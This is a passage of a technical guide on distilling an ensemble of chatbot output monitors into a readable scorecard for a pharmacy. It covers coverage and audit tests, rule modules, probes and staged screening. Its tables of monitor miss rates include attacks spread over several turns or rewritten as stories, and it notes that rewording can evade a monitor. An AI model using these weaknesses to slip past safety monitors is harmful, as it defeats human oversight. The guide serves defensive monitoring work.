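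The result differed when Abbasi applied distance-based detectors to the networks' internal features, which are comparable to the activations a probe uses as input. With one of these detectors, the teacher's AUROC was 0.073 higher than that of the student trained without a teacher, and a student distilled in the ordinary way kept most of this advantage. But a student trained without a teacher on slightly softened labels gained even more. Abbasi added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the tests he had planned.

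Abbasi also followed the networks for up to 35 weeks after training and found that the gap between the ensemble and an ordinary distilled student narrowed. In the longest series, the ensemble's AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.784 and the student's from 0.854 to 0.793.

The pharmacy's engineer could run a similar test by removing every reply about veterinary medicines from the data before fitting the detectors or the student. He would then compare how many of the removed replies each of three monitors flags at the same false positive rate: the ensemble, the distilled student, and a small detector fitted directly to normal replies. Abbasi left out both whole categories of service and single services from familiar categories. The student without a teacher scored 0.846 on the single services and the ensemble 0.805, but the ensemble was slightly ahead when whole categories were left out. The engineer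 should therefore also remove something closer to the chatbot's usual work, such as all replies about one painkiller.

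## Testing whether people can audit the result

Coverage tests score the monitor's verdicts, but whether people can audit the monitor depends partly on the people. The engineer therefore has to give people who can see the rule an auditor's tasks and compare their answers with those of people who can't. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) observe in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that researchers often skip this step and treat a model as interpretable because it makes sense to them.

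### Four tests

| Test | What participants do | What the comparison group gets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say whether the monitor will flag each of 40 replies | Past verdicts, but no rule | Share correct |
| Planted fault | Say whether the monitor has a fault, and where | Past verdicts, but no rule | Faults found, minus false reports |
| Repair | Change one rule so that the monitor catches a set of missed replies | An opaque monitor that they can retrain | Similar replies recovered, and other verdicts changed |
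| Gaps | Mark the types of harm that the monitor mostly misses | Past verdicts, but no rule | Share of types marked correctly |

Both groups need monitors that give the same verdicts. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from different verdicts rather than from how readable the monitors are.

The prediction test needs equal numbers of flagged and passed replies, because a participant who always answered "pass" on a random sample would score about 99%. It should also include harmful replies that the monitor passes and harmless ones that it flags, since participants can guess most other verdicts from common sense.

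The engineer should run this test in two versions. The pharmacy's scorecard flags a reply if 3M + 2E − 2P is at least 4, where M stands for controlled medicine, E for evading staff and P for pharmacist. In the first version, participants get the values of M, E and P, which tests whether they can apply the scorecard. In the second, they get only the reply, which also tests whether they agree with the monitor on what counts as avoiding the attention of staff. Scores of 95% with the values and 70% without them would mean that people understand the arithmetic but not the inputs.

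For the planted-fault test, the engineer might make E fire only when a reply contains the word "staff", so that the monitor misses the codeine reply. Half of the monitors that participants inspect should have no fault. The score is the percentage of altered monitors in which participants report a fault, minus the same percentage for sound monitors, so someone who always reports a fault scores zero. If participants report a fault in 15 of 20 altered monitors and 7 of 20 sound ones, they score 75% − 35%, or 40 percentage points.

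The repair test can use the 12 fraud outputs that the student missed in the paired comparison. Participants see six of them and change the rule, and the engineer checks whether the new rule catches the other six. He also runs the old and new rules on 10,000 logged replies and counts any other verdicts that change. A participant who adds a feature for the word "refund" might catch all six but also flag hundreds of harmless replies about returned items.

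The answer key for the gap test is the monitor's measured recall on each type of harm. The list of features isn't good enough, because a monitor can have a rule for a harm and still miss most examples of it.

### How people perform with readable models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known warning against skipping these tests. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that computed a simple weighted sum of either two or eight features. For each version, some participants saw the weights and others didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model varied.

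In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Showing people a model's weights can therefore make its predictions harder to guess if there are too many weights.

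The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though their screens showed the $350,000 weight. The result held when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. On another unusual apartment, people without a model gave better estimates than people with one.

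Two changes to the procedure helped participants who saw the model's weights. When they wrote down their own estimates before learning about the model, they corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The pharmacy could do the same by having its auditor judge each reply before she sees its points, and by marking replies with rare combinations of features.

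These participants were laypeople who wanted a good price estimate. An auditor whose job is to find mistakes may notice more, so the planted-fault test should use the people who will do the auditing.

Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity slow readers down. Their participants read sets of "if" rules about the meals or medicines of fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They predicted the system's recommendation, checked a given recommendation, or decided whether a change to one input would alter the answer. The ranges below cover the meal and medicine versions:

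| Change | Extra time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more item in each line's result | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant |
| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out in each line | 8 to 13 seconds |
| Asking about a changed input instead of a prediction | 9 to 21 seconds |

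A new concept added about as much time as six more lines. This matters for a monitor because an auditor must learn what each feature means before she can use the rule. A limit on the number of lines could make a monitor harder to read if the engineer meets it by inventing more concepts. The comparison is loose, though, because the aliens' concepts were exact combinations of listed conditions, while "avoiding the attention of staff" has no exact definition.

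None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Long rules might still lead auditors into mistakes, because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and kept only the 367 of 900 who passed a set of practice questions. Participants were significantly less accurate on questions about changed inputs than on predictions. An auditor will often ask such questions, for example whether the monitor would still have flagged the codeine reply if it had mentioned a pharmacist.

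Asking people whether they understand the monitor can't replace these tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses on models for text and tabular data, and found that participants' ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them work out how a changed input would affect the model's output. Ratings can still carry some information, since Lage's participants rated the slower tasks as harder, although they may also have disliked those tasks because slower work earned less per hour.

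All three studies tested prediction, and the apartment study also tested whether people notice errors. None used a distilled monitor, and none tested whether people can repair a rule or find the harms it leaves out.

### Agreement in verdicts and agreement in reasons

A person can read a monitor perfectly and still be wrong about why the ensemble would have flagged a reply. Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement in verdicts, from internal fidelity, which is agreement in how two models reach them. One way to measure internal fidelity is to rank the features by their importance in each model and compare the rankings with Kendall's tau. With $n$ features, $C$ pairs that both models rank in the same order and $D$ pairs that they rank in opposite orders,

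$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

If the ensemble depends most on M, then E, then P, and the student depends most on M, then P, then E, two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is 1/3. This compares the models overall and doesn't show whether they depended on the same things for a particular reply.

J-Miner's results allow a comparison case by case. When a text reader replaced the classifier as the source of the scorecard's 16 variables, Gao and colleagues checked both the final verdict and the variables, which serve as the recorded reasons:

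| Average over six tasks | Reader trained on the variables | Reader also trained on the classifier's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the classifier | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| Same verdict as the scorecard with the original variables | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| All 16 variables the same | 18.4% | 17.1% |
| Variables that differ | 3.7 | 4.2 |

Matching all 16 is a strict test, and both readers got about 12 right on average. Training on the probabilities improved the verdicts but made the reasons slightly less accurate. The contrast was greatest for sarcasm, where agreement on verdicts rose from 84.8% to 89.3% and the F1 score for the variables fell from 0.466 to 0.363.

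A scorecard's verdict can be correct even when its reasons are wrong, because errors change the verdict only if they push the total across the threshold. For example, a reply about the pharmacy's opening hours should score 0. If the monitor wrongly detects the purchase of a controlled medicine, the reply scores 3 and still passes. The log then contains a false statement about the reply, which tests that check only verdicts will miss.

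One of Gao and colleagues' examples is a tweet complaining that a film is "soooo bad". In the classifier's own variables, "amazing" was on and partly offset the negative ones, for a total of −2.3. The text reader dropped "amazing" and switched on seven more negative variables, for a total of −8.8. Both totals mean "negative", but an auditor who saw only the reader's version would think all the evidence was negative.

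Suppose the pharmacy's log for the codeine reply shows M and E present, P absent and a total of 5. The auditor can conclude that the deployed monitor reached its verdict in exactly this way, and that it would have passed the reply if it had detected P, because the total would have been 3. She can't conclude that the ensemble flagged similar replies for the same reasons, since the guard model might have reacted to the quantity of codeine. She also can't conclude that the reply contains no referral to a pharmacist, because the log shows only that the monitor didn't detect one.

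The engineer can test whether the words behind a reason matter to the original model. Gao and colleagues took the variable that contributed most to the scorecard's total, deleted the words that had triggered it, and measured how the classifier's score changed. The score moved in the predicted direction 12.5 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words. In one toxic comment, deleting "dark" and "shameless" reversed both the classifier's and the scorecard's verdicts, but deleting "won" and "best" changed neither. Deleting words can change several variables at once, so the test shows that those words matter but doesn't show that one variable caused the verdict. She could run the same test on every member of the ensemble.

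### Names that mislead

An auditor usually knows a feature only by its name. GateWatch's names come from Neuronpedia, a public website with machine-written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Spanioli and David call these descriptions "sometimes vague, and occasionally wrong", and warn that people may therefore misread even an exact rule. Besides the feature for crisis terminology, their question-answering circuit uses one described as phrases about social awareness or activism and another described as punctuation and formatting markers. Either the descriptions are wrong or the circuit has learned something odd about the data, and an auditor can't tell which from the rule alone.

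The name of the output can also mislead. GateWatch's clickbait circuit returns "true" for a factual headline, and its circuit for texts about a "living room" returns "true" when the phrase is absent, so anyone who relied on the task names would read both rules backwards.

Spanioli and David didn't test whether practitioners understand their rules more reliably than a list of a probe's largest weights. The prediction test could settle this if one group received the circuit and another received the weights of a probe that gives the same verdicts.

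Of the 64 variables that J-Miner selected, 63 had complete English words as names. A simpler way of reading the activations produced only 24 such names, and the rest were foreign-script characters and fragments of words. The simpler method's rules still matched the classifier about as well (90.8%, compared with 89.9% for J-Miner), so high fidelity does not guarantee readable names.

An ordinary word can also make a variable look clearer than it is. When Gao and colleagues ignored readings at positions without letters or digits, the toxicity scorecard's fidelity fell from 90.5% to 84.7%. So some of its evidence had come from positions such as punctuation marks, where an auditor would be unlikely to look for a variable called "hate". The word NOT can mislead too, because "NOT bad" in a J-Miner rule means only that the method didn't detect the variable "bad", not that the text is positive.

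The engineer can test feature names directly by giving people a feature's name and 40 replies and asking them which replies the feature fires on. A comparison group would get the name of an unrelated feature. Automated scores for machine-written descriptions take less work, but different scores may not be comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline that produces them.

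### Switching rules off one at a time

A monitor's form affects how safely someone can repair it. In a scorecard, all features share one threshold, so changing one feature's weight can alter verdicts that depended mainly on other features. If the monitor instead uses separate "flag" rules, removing a rule can unflag only the outputs that it alone flagged.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, built a system of this kind. Its rules check a chatbot's activations while the chatbot writes, and the service refuses the request if any active rule fires. They tested two sets of rules, one using a sparse autoencoder for the model Gemma-3-4B and the other using a transcoder, a related tool that also produces sparse features, for Qwen3-4B. Each set had four rules for types of harm and two for copyright, and used only 15 features in total.

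The table shows how often the rules for types of harm fired on harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection and on safe prompts from XSTest, a test of needless refusals:

| Rule | Its own type | Highest rate on another type | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder: chemical and biological | 58% | 5% (cybercrime) | 3% |
| Transcoder: cybercrime | 89% | 27% (illegal activity) | 2% |
| Transcoder: illegal activity | 52% | 36% (cybercrime) | 3% |
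| Transcoder: misinformation | 61% | 19% (other harm) | 1% |
| Autoencoder: chemical and biological | 52% | 3% (illegal activity) | 1% |
| Autoencoder: cybercrime | 90% | 47% (illegal activity) | 9% |
| Autoencoder: illegal activity | 33% | 37% (chemical and biological) | 4% |
| Autoencoder: misinformation | 71% | 17% (harassment and other harm) | 9% |

Seven of the eight rules fired most often on the type of prompt they were written for. The autoencoder's rule for illegal activity fired more often on chemical and biological prompts. The autoencoder's cybercrime rule also caught more prompts about illegal activity than the illegal activity rule did. An operator who switched off the cybercrime rule could therefore miss many of these prompts, and wouldn't expect that from the rule's name.

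A table like this can supply the correct answers for the gap test. Neither set has a rule for harassment, and no transcoder rule fired on more than 7% of harassment prompts. Together, the four transcoder rules would have caught at most 18%, even if no two of them fired on the same prompt. An auditor could notice the missing harassment rule by reading the list before any harassment occurred, but she would need the measured rates to see how weak the autoencoder's rule for illegal activity is.

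An operator can also test a rule before switching it on. Zhang and colleagues ran the chatbot once with refusals disabled and recorded the highest value each feature reached. A rule depends only on these values, and the service holds back every response until it is complete, so the record shows what any combination of rules would have released. For both sets, the predictions agreed with the deployed system on all 2,556 requests.

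With this method, Zhang and colleagues found that the transcoder's cybercrime rule alone lowered the share of cybercrime prompts that produced a harmful response from 46.5% to 1.0%. False refusals on the safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 2.7%. The autoencoder's chemical and biological rule was less effective, lowering the share of harmful responses to prompts of that type from 46.3% to 25.9%. The transcoder's rule against reproducing books raised the false refusal rate by 7 percentage points, so a service that doesn't need that rule can turn it off and keep the others. The pharmacy's engineer could make the same choice for each of his rules if the monitor logged its feature values.

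For every refusal, the system also records the rule, its score, its threshold and where in the response it fired. If several rules fire together, the record names only the one the operator ranks highest. Counting refusals per rule will therefore understate how often lower-ranked rules fire, especially where rules overlap as much as those for cybercrime and illegal activity. The engineer should limit who can see these records, because people who want to avoid a rule could read it too, a risk that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

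Zhang and colleagues chose the features and thresholds by searching the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, without using an ensemble as a teacher. They measured what the rules did, but not whether people could predict or repair them. Their results support giving a monitor separate rules that an operator can replay and switch off, but the pharmacy would still need to test whether its auditor notices a bad rule.

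## Deciding whether to replace the ensemble

An engineer who knows what his readable monitor misses and how well people can audit it still has to decide what to do with it, and he has four options.

| Arrangement | What decides each case | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The interpretable monitor | It loses few catches of any type, and people can audit it |
| Staged screening | The interpretable monitor if it is confident, otherwise the ensemble | It is reliable only on easy cases, and the ensemble is too expensive to run on everything |
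| Explanation | The ensemble | The company can't accept any coverage loss and needs only a rough account of what the ensemble does |
| No teacher | An interpretable monitor trained on human labels | Reviewers can label enough examples of every type of harm |

### Rudin's case against explanations

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument against the third arrangement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she writes that "Explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the opaque model everywhere, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users can't know whether to trust it in any particular case. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

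An explanation can misstate how a model reaches its verdicts even if it predicts them correctly. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such simple models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

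She recommends using an interpretable model from the start, and calls it a myth that this necessarily reduces accuracy. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. For certain high-stakes decisions, she proposes banning opaque models "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". Her weaker proposal would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable ones.

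Her objection to explanations is especially serious when flags are rare. An explanatory student with 99% fidelity disagrees with the pharmacy's ensemble on 1,000 replies a day. The ensemble flags only 1,168 a day, so the student could be wrong about most of the flagged replies. The objection doesn't apply to a distilled monitor that makes the decisions itself. But if interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, it is unclear why the engineer needs a teacher.

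In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin limits the claim about accuracy to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. On such problems, many different models perform about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) suggests that policymakers could cite this noise as a reason to require interpretable models by default in many high-stakes decisions. Rudin considers language and vision non-noisy and says complex neural networks dominate there.

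A monitor could face either kind of problem, depending on its input. A guard model reads the full text, and neural networks do best on that kind of input. Once the engineer has reduced each reply to six features, harmful and harmless replies can look identical, so the problem becomes noisy. The theory therefore suggests that a scorecard can match other models that use the same six features, but not that it can match the guard.

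Rudin also rejects the argument that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. In her view, a well-designed credit score would improve only if the borrower became more creditworthy. Her reasoning is less convincing for a monitor, because a user can get the chatbot to reword a harmful reply without making it less harmful. The pharmacy can show its auditor the rule without publishing it.

### What a teacher adds

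The main objection to Rudin is that labels of rare harms are scarce. At a base rate of 0.2%, finding 300 harmful replies in a random sample would take reviewers about 2,500 hours at a minute per reply. An ensemble can label as many replies as the company can afford to run it on, including artificial ones, as in Bastani and colleagues' method. Frosst and Hinton (2017) report in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* that a tree trained with the help of a neural network generalised better than one learned directly from the training data. A teacher can also supply its activations, and Boix-Adserà's algorithm, which uses them, is faster than the fastest known algorithms for learning decision trees from data or queries.

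However, more labels from the ensemble don't correct its mistakes. J-Miner's refit to true labels suggests the source of the labels matters little when both kinds are plentiful, but it doesn't show what happens when human labels are scarce.

The engineer could also have people label only the replies that the ensemble flags. They would find 300 harmful replies in about 34 hours, but the ensemble already catches all of these.

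### An experiment that would separate the two views

The engineer could train four scorecards with the same features and the same maximum length, and vary only the labels:

| Scorecard | Labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | Human labels on random replies |
| 2 | Human labels on replies that the ensemble flags, plus some random ones |
| 3 | The ensemble's verdicts on 500,000 replies |
| 4 | The same verdicts, with human corrections |

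He would give the three scorecards that use human labels the same number of reviewer hours, and repeat the experiment with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 hours. He must choose the features without looking at the ensemble's verdicts, or the ensemble will influence all four scorecards. The test should compare recall on each type of harm at the same false positive rate. It should include harmful replies from customer complaints and past incidents, so that the ensemble's misses count against the ensemble.

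If Rudin's view holds for monitors, the first scorecard should come close to the ensemble's recall with as many reviewer hours as a company can pay for, and the third should have no advantage. If the reply to her is right, the third should do better on rare harms, but its lead should shrink as reviewers label more. A company could use the number of hours at which the lead disappears to decide whether it needs a teacher. If the second scorecard does as well as the third, the ensemble is useful mainly for finding harmful replies, and people can judge them.

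The engineer should also train an opaque model on each set of labels. If that model fails on the same harms as the scorecard, the labels are probably the cause. If only the scorecard fails, its features or the form of its rule are too limited. No published study appears to have made this comparison for monitors of chatbot outputs.

### What staged screening can save

If the first monitor costs $s$ per reply, the ensemble costs $c$, and the first monitor passes on a share $d$ of replies, the average cost is

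$$s + d\,c.$$

The saving is large only if both $s$ and $d$ are small. A scorecard that gets its features by querying the guard model has a high $s$, because the guard model still has to process every reply.

The best evidence on staging comes from activation probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. This is a different task from detecting harmful outputs. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe used about a millionth of the computing of language models that performed comparably.

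They then sent the conversations on which the probe was least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama model of 8 billion parameters, sending 40% of conversations worked as well as sending all of them. This staged approach typically matched a monitor's performance with a half to a third of the compute, but it did not beat the strongest monitor, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

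The pharmacy couldn't choose uncertain cases the way McKenzie and colleagues did. They forwarded the conversations whose scores were closest to the median, in test sets where half the conversations were high-stakes. At the pharmacy, the median reply is plainly harmless and the borderline replies are near the 99th percentile, so this method would send the ensemble thousands of routine replies and skip the doubtful ones.

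Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used two thresholds instead. Their system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and asks a language model about anything in between. They tested it on requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a monitor:

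| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known tricks to evade safeguards | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |
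| All test sets, weighted | Both | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. When it passed 8% of cases to Flash, the combined system had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a two-stage system like this can beat Flash at about 2% of its cost. If all prompts cost the same, passing on 8% of them would cost about 8% as much as running Flash on everything, so the two figures probably describe different thresholds or prompts of different lengths.

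The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The weighted error also counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a miss, so this error could fall even if the system missed more attacks of one type.

Probes need little extra compute because the chatbot has already computed the activations they use, but they aren't interpretable. These results therefore show how much staging can save but don't measure how much accuracy a company would lose by making the first stage interpretable. A scorecard might be inconclusive more often than a probe, which would increase $d$ and reduce the saving.

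### How much of a staged system an auditor can read

*Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes a staged system whose first stage is an interpretable model that replaces an opaque one on some cases. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) tested such systems on tabular data in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*. A short rule list decides the cases it covers, and an opaque model decides the rest. On two census datasets, the rule list could handle about 70% of cases without making the whole system less accurate than the opaque model alone. One of these lists had six rules.

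Ferry and colleagues define transparency as the share of cases that the readable part decides. This number can be misleading for a monitor. A rule that passes every reply about opening hours might decide 70% of the pharmacy's traffic, which would make transparency 70%. But if the ensemble still makes all 1,168 flags, the auditor can't explain any of them. The engineer should therefore also report the share of flags, and of harmful replies, that the readable part decides.

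### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

The engineer also needs a way to recognise the replies on which the first monitor is likely to be wrong. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained separate models to estimate this for guard models. Each one receives a text $x$ and the guard's verdict $\hat y$, and estimates the probability that the verdict matches the true label $y$:

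$$c(x,\hat y)=\Pr(y=\hat y \mid x,\hat y).$$

To create training data, Faulkner and colleagues ran three guards on labelled texts and recorded whether each verdict was right. They used 13 datasets, mostly of harmful requests and attacks on language models, and tested each estimator on a dataset left out of its training. This matters because a monitor in use will also receive unfamiliar texts.

The guards were right on only 58 to 69% of the texts, averaged over the datasets. GPT-5.4 was right 84% of the time when it judged whether the weakest guard's verdicts were correct, compared with 58% for always trusting the guard. Smaller estimators helped less but gave numerical scores, which Faulkner and colleagues used to rank the verdicts. They could hold the error rate to 15% by keeping only the highest-ranked 37.5% to 52.0% of verdicts, depending on the guard, but the system would have to leave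 the rest undecided.

The estimated probabilities were unreliable on unfamiliar datasets. Even the best estimator's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank verdicts and pass the doubtful ones on, but not to estimate how often a guard is right.

The pharmacy could train a similar estimator on replies that reviewers have checked and send the 5,000 most doubtful replies a day to the ensemble. It should rank passed and flagged replies separately. Wrong flags are far more common than wrong passes, so a single ranking could fill all 5,000 places with false alarms and send the ensemble none of the missed harms.

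An opaque estimator also makes the system harder to audit, because it determines which of the scorecard's verdicts are final. The engineer should first try a rule that the auditor can read, such as forwarding every reply that scores 2 or 3 when the threshold is 4. He should add the estimator only if it finds considerably more of the scorecard's misses while forwarding the same number of replies.

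### Limits to set before the test

There appear to be no established limits for replacing an ensemble, so the pharmacy has to choose its own and should write them down before the final test. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on a scorecard will find it easy to decide afterwards that 12 missed fraud replies are acceptable.

Suppose the pharmacy sets these limits:

- **Loss:** for every type of harm, the 95% upper limit on the share of the ensemble's catches that the monitor loses is at most 10%.
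- **False alarms:** the whole system flags at most 1% of harmless replies.
- **Audit:** the pharmacy's own auditors score at least 50 points on the planted-fault test, and clearly more than people who see only past verdicts.

The earlier paired test of 400 harmful outputs would then give:

| Type of harm | Ensemble's catches | Lost | 95% upper limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 140 | 4 | 6% | Yes |
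| Medicine misuse | 81 | 3 | 9% | Yes |
| Self-harm | 89 | 5 | 11% | No |
| Fraud | 44 | 12 | 40% | No |

The scorecard can't replace the ensemble yet. On self-harm it lost only 5.6% of the catches, so a larger test on new examples might show that it's within the limit. Fraud requires a change to the system, and the engineer could either add a fraud feature to the scorecard or keep the small fraud classifier running and flag whatever either monitor flags. The classifier's false alarms count towards the 1% allowed, so he might have to raise the scorecard's threshold and test the combination again.

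The limits lead to a simple order of preference:

1. If a monitor trained on human labels alone meets all three limits, use it, because it doesn't depend on the ensemble's verdicts.
2. Otherwise, if the distilled monitor meets them, let it replace the ensemble.
3. If it fails only the limit on losses, use it for staged screening, provided that the staged system meets all three limits.
4. If people can't audit it, keep the ensemble.

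In the last case, the company can still give the auditor a readable summary of the ensemble's behaviour. The log should show every reply on which the summary and the ensemble disagree, so that she doesn't mistake the summary's reasons for the ensemble's.

### When to distil again

The first reason to consider distilling again is a change to one of the ensemble's members. The engineer should run the new version of that member on the stored transfer set and count how many of the ensemble's verdicts change for each type of harm. If almost none change, he can keep the current student. If the scorecard takes its features from the changed member, he has to repeat the coverage test however many verdicts change.

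A policy change can make the ensemble's old verdicts wrong. If the pharmacy bars the chatbot from recommending doses above the one on the leaflet, an ensemble built for the old policy will keep labelling such replies "harmless". The engineer can add a feature for these replies directly to the scorecard. If the new policy is too complicated for that, he has to update the ensemble or collect human labels before distilling again.

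The third reason is growing disagreement between the student and the ensemble, which he can detect only if he keeps the ensemble available. Suppose he runs the ensemble on 1,000 random replies a day, and the student disagreed with it on 1% of replies at launch. He should expect about 70 disagreements a week, and more than 95 would be unlikely by chance. But a week's sample contains only about 14 harmful replies, too few to reveal a new weakness on fraud. He should therefore take a second sample from riskier topics, such as payments and controlled medicines, and track its disagreements separately.

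Reviewers should read the new disagreements before anyone retrains the student. If customers have started asking about a new medicine and the student misses harmful replies about it, the engineer needs to add those replies to the transfer set and distil again. If instead an updated guard has begun to flag harmless replies, distilling again would teach the student the guard's mistake.
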